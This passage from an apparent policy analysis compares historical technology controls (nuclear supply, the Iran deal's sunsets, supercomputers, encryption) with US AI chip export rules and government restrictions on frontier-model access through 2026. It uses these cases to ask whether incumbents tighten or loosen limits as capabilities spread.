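No government has yet had to decide whether to lift an agreed limit on AI, so predictions about how incumbents would behave remain untested. Governments facing similar choices about other technologies have sometimes favored tighter limits and sometimes relaxed them. They tightened the rules on nuclear exports after India tested a nuclear device, and the United States left a nuclear deal with Iran partly because the deal's limits would expire. But the United States kept loosening its controls on fast computers and encryption as both became common.

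### Nuclear supply after India's test

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promises all its members "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. But civilian technology can also produce bomb material. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for weapons, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel.

India, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold it, and the United States had supplied heavy water. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, Kissinger, then secretary of state, chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference. The first American proposal asked for "special restraints" on exports of enrichment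 and reprocessing technology.

Seven nuclear suppliers met in London in 1975, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Soviet Union joined the Western exporters, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account of superpower collusion. The meeting led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

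Treaty members could still buy reactors if they accepted inspections, but a group of exporting countries had decided how far the treaty's promise covered enrichment and reprocessing. India, which later complained of "nuclear apartheid", regained broad access to the nuclear market only in 2008, when the group exempted it from a rule that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to inspectors.

The controls may have been weaker than they looked. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state could build gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, without foreign help. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed up to 12,000 people and covered 44 acres. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and enrich enough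 uranium for a bomb each year. By 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. MIT News reported Kemp's finding that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. He suggests that governments may need to focus on why states want nuclear weapons.

The history of the centrifuge only partly fits Kemp's argument. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. These states had foreign help, though they might still have succeeded without it, but more slowly. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Either the controls work better than Kemp thinks, or most states that could build a bomb don't want one.

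### The sunsets in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers is the closest precedent for a dated sunset on a restricted technology. Iran agreed to run no more than about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years, and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, whereas weapons usually need about 90%. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which was set to end on 18 October 2025.

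Iran already had centrifuges by then, so the deal limited how much it enriched but could not take away its knowledge of how to enrich. American critics objected that Iran could keep every promise and still be free to enrich on a large scale once the limits expired. President Donald Trump called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" when he withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and then restored American sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The president who made the deal had left office, so this is a clear example of what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem.

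Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. That August, Britain, France and Germany invoked "snapback", a procedure in Resolution 2231 for restoring the old UN sanctions. They cited Iran's violations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). The snapback is weaker evidence of bad faith than the American withdrawal, because Iran was by then far outside the limits.

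The end date probably encouraged the three countries to act when they did. Crowell notes in *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran* (2025) that the snapback procedure would also expire on 18 October. After that, they would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Russia and China proposed a delay, but only four of the Council's 15 members voted for it, Trend (2025) reported. The old UN resolutions, including a ban on enrichment, took effect again on 27 September, three weeks before they would have ended for good.

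Iran got more than two years of relief from American sanctions. The UN arms embargo also ended on schedule in 2020, despite an American attempt to restore the UN's earlier sanctions, but it returned with those sanctions in 2025. Resolution 2231's final date still had some effect. Iran, Russia and China wrote to the UN that the resolution had expired and that nobody had to enforce the earlier sanctions, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Soufan Center expected Russia and China to mostly ignore the sanctions, in *UN Sanctions on Iran Are Reimposed* (2025). A sunset can partly take effect even when some incumbents cancel it, if others disagree.

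### High-performance computers

The United States required licences to export high-performance computers because they help design weapons, break codes and manage battles. It set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), but chips improved so quickly that ordinary machines kept crossing it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) notes that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers managed 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

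Officials responded by repeatedly raising the limit. The table shows the level above which sales to countries such as China, Russia and India needed a licence.

| Year | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
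| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The computer limit rose 974-fold in ten years, or about twofold a year, as American officials followed the market. They could have kept a given weapons simulation out of reach by leaving the limit unchanged, because the simulation needs roughly as many operations on a new chip as on an old one. The MIRI draft would go further and have officials lower the limit on AI training as methods improved.

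Under American law, an item has "foreign availability" if controlled countries can get it from non-American sources, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, applied this test to computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and concluded that they did not meet it. American companies dominated the market and reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in the controlled countries. China, India and Russia built only a few machines of their own, and those were worse than American ones.

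The Commerce Department, which ran the controls, dismissed foreign availability as a "Cold War concept". It thought computers sold in such large numbers that nobody could control them. But GAO found that officials had relied on manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-produced chips, not on actual sales. In August 2000, for example, they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected 26,000-MTOPS machines to be widely available in early 2001.

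The stronger argument for relaxing the controls was that buyers could link ordinary computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. An Indian research centre already had a cluster, though clusters took more work to run than a single large machine.

Excluded states therefore got ordinary fast computers, and some got better ones illegally. Smugglers sent 17 American machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to GAO (1998). But the fastest computers improved too. In January 2005 the fastest could perform 92 trillion operations a second, nearly 500 times the licence limit, although the two measures are only roughly comparable. This supports the view that leaders stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

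### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of guessing it, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit key. Until late 1996, the United States generally allowed exports only of encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. In January 1997, someone broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. At that speed, a 56-bit key would take about 26 years.

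Encryption spread easily because anyone could copy the software. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email security program with keys far longer than the export rules permitted. MIT Press printed its source code in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop publication. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the survey, but the researchers listed the products so that others could check them.

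The government first tried to let encryption spread while keeping the ability to read messages. In 1993 it promoted the Clipper chip, with federal agencies holding the keys. In December 1996 it raised the export limit to 56 bits, and removed the limit for products that left a spare key with a third party. Industry objected to both plans. The Clinton administration agreed to loosen the controls in September 1999, as a bill to do so headed for a vote in the House of Representatives.

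The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to private buyers after a technical review, and let programmers publish open-source code if they notified the government. It still required a licence for many sales to foreign governments and kept restrictions on seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism.

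Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute the loosening of export controls on cryptography mainly to the internet and open-source software. They also mention a free-speech lawsuit and the military's wish to buy cheaper commercial products. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in exports, but they judge that the controls succeeded for 40 of their 50 years.

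People and companies in most excluded states ended up with encryption as strong as Americans had. Their governments got less, because Washington kept tighter controls on products that protect national communications networks, which American intelligence agencies most wanted to monitor.

### What separates tightening from letting go

Incumbents' responses seem to depend on how dangerous the item is, whether they still control something that others need, and whether their own companies lose sales.

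| Case | Danger | Remaining bottleneck | Sales at risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear supply | Very high | Enrichment and reprocessing, though Kemp disputes it | Some | Tightened |
| Iran deal | Very high | Weak, since Iran could build centrifuges | Some | Cancelled the sunset |
| Computers | Moderate | Only the fastest machines | Potentially large | Raised the limit repeatedly |
| Encryption | Mostly lost intelligence | Almost none | Large | Dropped most controls |

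How dangerous a technology is probably matters most. Fast computers had military value, and an Energy Department study found that they could help China's nuclear programme considerably, especially if a treaty banned testing. But a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on a personal computer. Relaxing the limit therefore helped existing nuclear powers improve their weapons without giving any country its first bomb, whereas exporting an enrichment plant might give a country the means to build one.

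A bottleneck makes tightening more effective, but incumbents may tighten without one. If Kemp is right, export controls stopped being a reliable barrier to enrichment decades ago, yet the suppliers kept them. The United States also used sanctions and bombs against Iran, which do not depend on controlling supply. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which still applied in June 2026, allows the president to keep a control even after an item passes the foreign availability test. The president must then negotiate with the countries that supply the item to try to end its availability from them.

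Fear of losing sales can be enough to loosen controls. GAO found no lost computer sales, and even in 2004 China bought only about 3% of American exports of computers and components. The losses were easier to see in encryption. The German company Brokat won half of Europe's internet banking market after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

Suppliers can reduce this pressure by agreeing not to undercut one another, as the nuclear exporters did. The United States and Japan had a similar agreement on supercomputers, but in 1993 the United States raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS on its own. Japan protested, then raised its own limit to 1,500 MTOPS.

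### How far the cases resemble AI

Encryption is the closest precedent for open-weight models and published methods, because one copy can supply everyone. But encryption mostly protects its users, while a capable AI model could also help its users attack others, so incumbents have more reason to resist the spread of AI.

Fast computers resemble AI chips in that buyers can link weaker machines, and a fixed limit soon becomes outdated. The computers became hard to control because manufacturers expected to sell tens of thousands of the processors inside them each month. The best AI chips also sell in large numbers, but most go to big data centres, and one company's factories make nearly all of them.

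Nuclear supply controls resemble AI restrictions in the danger that governments fear and in the offer of peaceful benefits in return for restraint. But an enrichment plant has few customers, whereas hospitals and tax offices may want the same AI model that worries a defence ministry. The Iran deal is the best guide to how incumbents treat a sunset because it had real end dates. But its limits applied to a single country that its opponents already distrusted, while an AI agreement would restrict many states that nobody suspects of anything.

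Four cases cannot show which condition decides the outcome. The most dangerous items also had the smallest civilian markets, so danger and lost sales predict the same responses. Both relaxations came in the years after the Cold War, when the United States had less to fear from its rivals, which may explain them as well as any feature of the technology. The two nuclear cases overlap, and the United States led or helped lead the response in all four. The cases are also well known, and controls that governments quietly kept or dropped might show a different pattern.

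Advanced AI also combines conditions that mostly occurred separately in these cases. Some governments fear it as they fear nuclear technology, but companies earn large sums by selling it, and chips remain a bottleneck while published weights do not. Incumbents might therefore tighten some controls on excluded states and relax others. They could let ordinary models spread while restricting chips and the most dangerous capabilities, much as the United States dropped licence requirements on encryption for private buyers but kept them for products that protect national networks.

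## How the United States and AI companies have restricted access since 2022

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, which gives four years of evidence on whether incumbents tighten restrictions as capabilities spread. None of these controls had a promised end date, so they can't show how a government treats a sunset. But officials repeatedly had to decide whether to keep a restriction while Chinese companies were catching up, and they sometimes relaxed it.

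### Ten changes to the chip controls

| Date | Change | Direction | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter | Limit China's computing power |
| October 2023 | More chips and more countries covered | Tighter | Close gaps in the first rule |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter | Control the global spread of chips |
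| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | Not published |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule no longer enforced | Looser | Protests from industry and allies |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Sales and trade talks |
| September 2025 | Controls on listed companies extended to firms they own | Tighter | Stop purchases through subsidiaries |
| November 2025 | That extension suspended for a year | Looser | Trade truce with China |
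| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 | Looser | Sales, with limits to protect the American lead |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres serving Chinese companies | Tighter | Chips reaching barred users |

Washington tightened six times and loosened four, though this count treats a letter to one company the same as a worldwide licensing system. The timing is evidence against the claim that a shrinking lead causes tightening. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began. Officials loosened the controls in January 2026, when China was only months behind.

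The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into the three tiers described earlier. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, the rule also controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Commerce published the rule five days before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have prompted it.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The same day, the department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Officials were worried about a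 Chinese competitor even as they decided to let American chips spread more freely.

Commerce drafted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The department did not formally repeal most of the original rule until that November. For 18 months, countries in the middle tier faced a rule that Washington had not repealed but was not enforcing.

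Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 Commerce told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In July, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce can impose such a requirement overnight by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which it is doing more often, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Commerce doesn't publish these letters, so outsiders can't easily check whether R1's release three months earlier influenced the H20 letter.

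### What the H200 rule and its successor protect

Before January 2026, American officials presumed that they would refuse any application to sell the H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a review of each application. Sellers must show that exports won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a given chip to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received.

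The rule's introduction cites the need to maintain American technological superiority and does not mention Chinese progress. Regulations already allowed case-by-case review where an equivalent foreign product needed no American licence, but Commerce created a separate category for the H200 instead of relying on that provision. It said the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Officials were therefore protecting a relative lead while accepting that China would get a capability they had previously withheld.

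The rule of November 2026 tightened restrictions instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or a third of the 2,300 chips in the earlier example of a $10 million training run.

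The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. A Brazilian ministry may therefore need a licence when an American cloud company in Brazil does not. Commerce cited the risk that chips sold to one buyer would be diverted to another who is barred from having them, not the five countries' own progress in AI. Congress was also pressing the department. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats wanted records of an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore.

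On the same day that the United States tightened its controls on chips, the rule also removed the export classification for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created.

### Companies that hold back their own models

AI companies began restricting access before the government did. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model for disinformation. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, citing concern that people would use it for hacking.

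Anthropic most plausibly restricted Mythos for safety, since doing so meant giving up sales. It may also have gained from the publicity. Two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Competition then widened access further. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity, but in July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and perhaps, to a lesser extent, from Moonshot's Kimi K3. The tightening argument leaves out that companies that sell access can respond to a rival's progress by offering customers more.

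### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered allies, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

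The dispute began when a company, reportedly Amazon, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the flaw gave users something like a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

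Commerce's letter relied on a power to control emerging technology and on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). China was relevant because it might misuse an American model. The published accounts don't suggest that the order responded to better Chinese models.

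The legal theory was new. Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet did not count as an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

Politics probably influenced the choice of target. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, calling the order "cartoonish" because the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China. But Anthropic had advertised how dangerous the underlying model was, and a security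 concern would have been reasonable even if the blanket ban was not.

Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Users got the models back the next day. Rozenshtein had predicted that both sides would want a quick settlement, since a long ban could damage confidence in American AI companies. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models.

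### A review that companies can hardly refuse

Ten days before the Anthropic order, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The order stated that it did not authorise a licensing requirement. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days with each model, but the final version allowed 30. According to Lawfare, the most vocal objection to the draft was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. Fear of a close rival seems to have weakened the restriction before it was signed.

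OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and received clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the Anthropic order, no developer could treat such requests as optional. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had also begun choosing which organisations got early access. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

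Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, also made the case in Lawfare. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published the framework in October. Outsiders could not tell whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A country hoping to rent American AI would therefore not know the terms on which Washington might refuse.

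The framework has a large exemption for American open models. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only closed models with leading cyber skills would go through the review, so an American company can publish the weights of an equally capable model without it. The exemption is hard to explain on safety grounds and makes more sense as a way to help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

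### Distillation and Chinese open-weight models

Chinese progress much more explicitly motivates the campaign against copying. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5's safeguards cover distillation as well as hacking and biology, and that they pass blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps every user's traffic for 30 days, which could help it detect systematic copying.

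In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, the committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

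Like Anthropic, the chairs attribute much of China's apparent progress to copying American models. They also say that American firms are helping to supply training data for Chinese models, a practice that tighter rules on distillation would not stop.

The report says the assumption that Chinese models stay safely six months behind "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The main evidence is the earlier-described finding by Anthropic employees that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks five months after Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's October estimate still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The two results differ by only a month or two, and a five-month lag would mainly alarm people who had relied on a six-month lead.

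Most of the measurements discussed earlier put the lag of open-weight models at several months, but Chow wrote in July that, after releases by Moonshot and Alibaba, the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article discloses.

The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. They think AI models could be harder to remove because a company can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products.

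Such restrictions would limit who uses Chinese models in America, but a government ministry in another country could still download them. China may pose a greater threat to that ministry's access, because it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, it would join the United States in tightening access, and Chinese companies release most of the leading open-weight models.

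Others in Washington want more open weights. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Any attempt to license weights would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections even so. If supporters of American open models prevail, excluded states will be able to download more models as the United States competes with China.

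### Whether the 18 days pushed states towards open weights

The June order showed that customers can lose access to a hosted model in an evening through no fault of their own. It did not exempt allies. But Kahn notes that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available while the order was in force. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued over the order, which the government withdrew less than three weeks after issuing it.

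Suppose a hosted frontier model is worth 100 a day to a ministry and a downloaded one is worth 80. If access to the hosted model is interrupted for 19 days every two years, the ministry loses 1,900 without a substitute, or 380 if it keeps a downloaded model ready. If it uses only the downloaded model, it loses 20 a day, or 14,600 over two years. Leaving aside hardware costs, it therefore takes much less interruption to justify a backup than a complete switch, unless the ministry fears a permanent cut-off or a threat of one during a dispute.

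Alex Stamos, a security executive, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The researcher Niels Provos complained in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* that the US policy gave companies everywhere a reason to choose cheap Chinese models.

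Governments mostly made statements. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quoted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warning against ever having only one option. New Space Economy's *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore?* (2026) reported that a European Commission spokesperson called the order another illustration of why Europe needed technological sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reported similar appeals from French and Dutch politicians.

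The order's effect on what governments did is harder to show. The EU had launched its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. RUSI argues that the cut-off may push more countries towards open weights, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. These examples suggest that the order strengthened plans already under way. Many European politicians also wanted models of their own, and a cap on training could forbid building those, though not downloading Chinese ones.

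The next order may be easier for Washington to sustain. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality. If the company can identify foreign users, it won't need to disconnect Americans as well, so fewer American customers will press the government to relent.

In the earlier bargaining model, access to hosted AI looked like a good reward for signing an agreement because incumbents can deny it to states that refuse. The June order shows that they can also withdraw it from states that have cooperated. Ten years of access worth 1 a year is worth 6.14 today at the model's discount rate. If a state expects a 10% chance each year of losing access permanently (an invented figure), those ten years are worth only 3.9, and incumbents would have to offer nearly 60% more to compensate.
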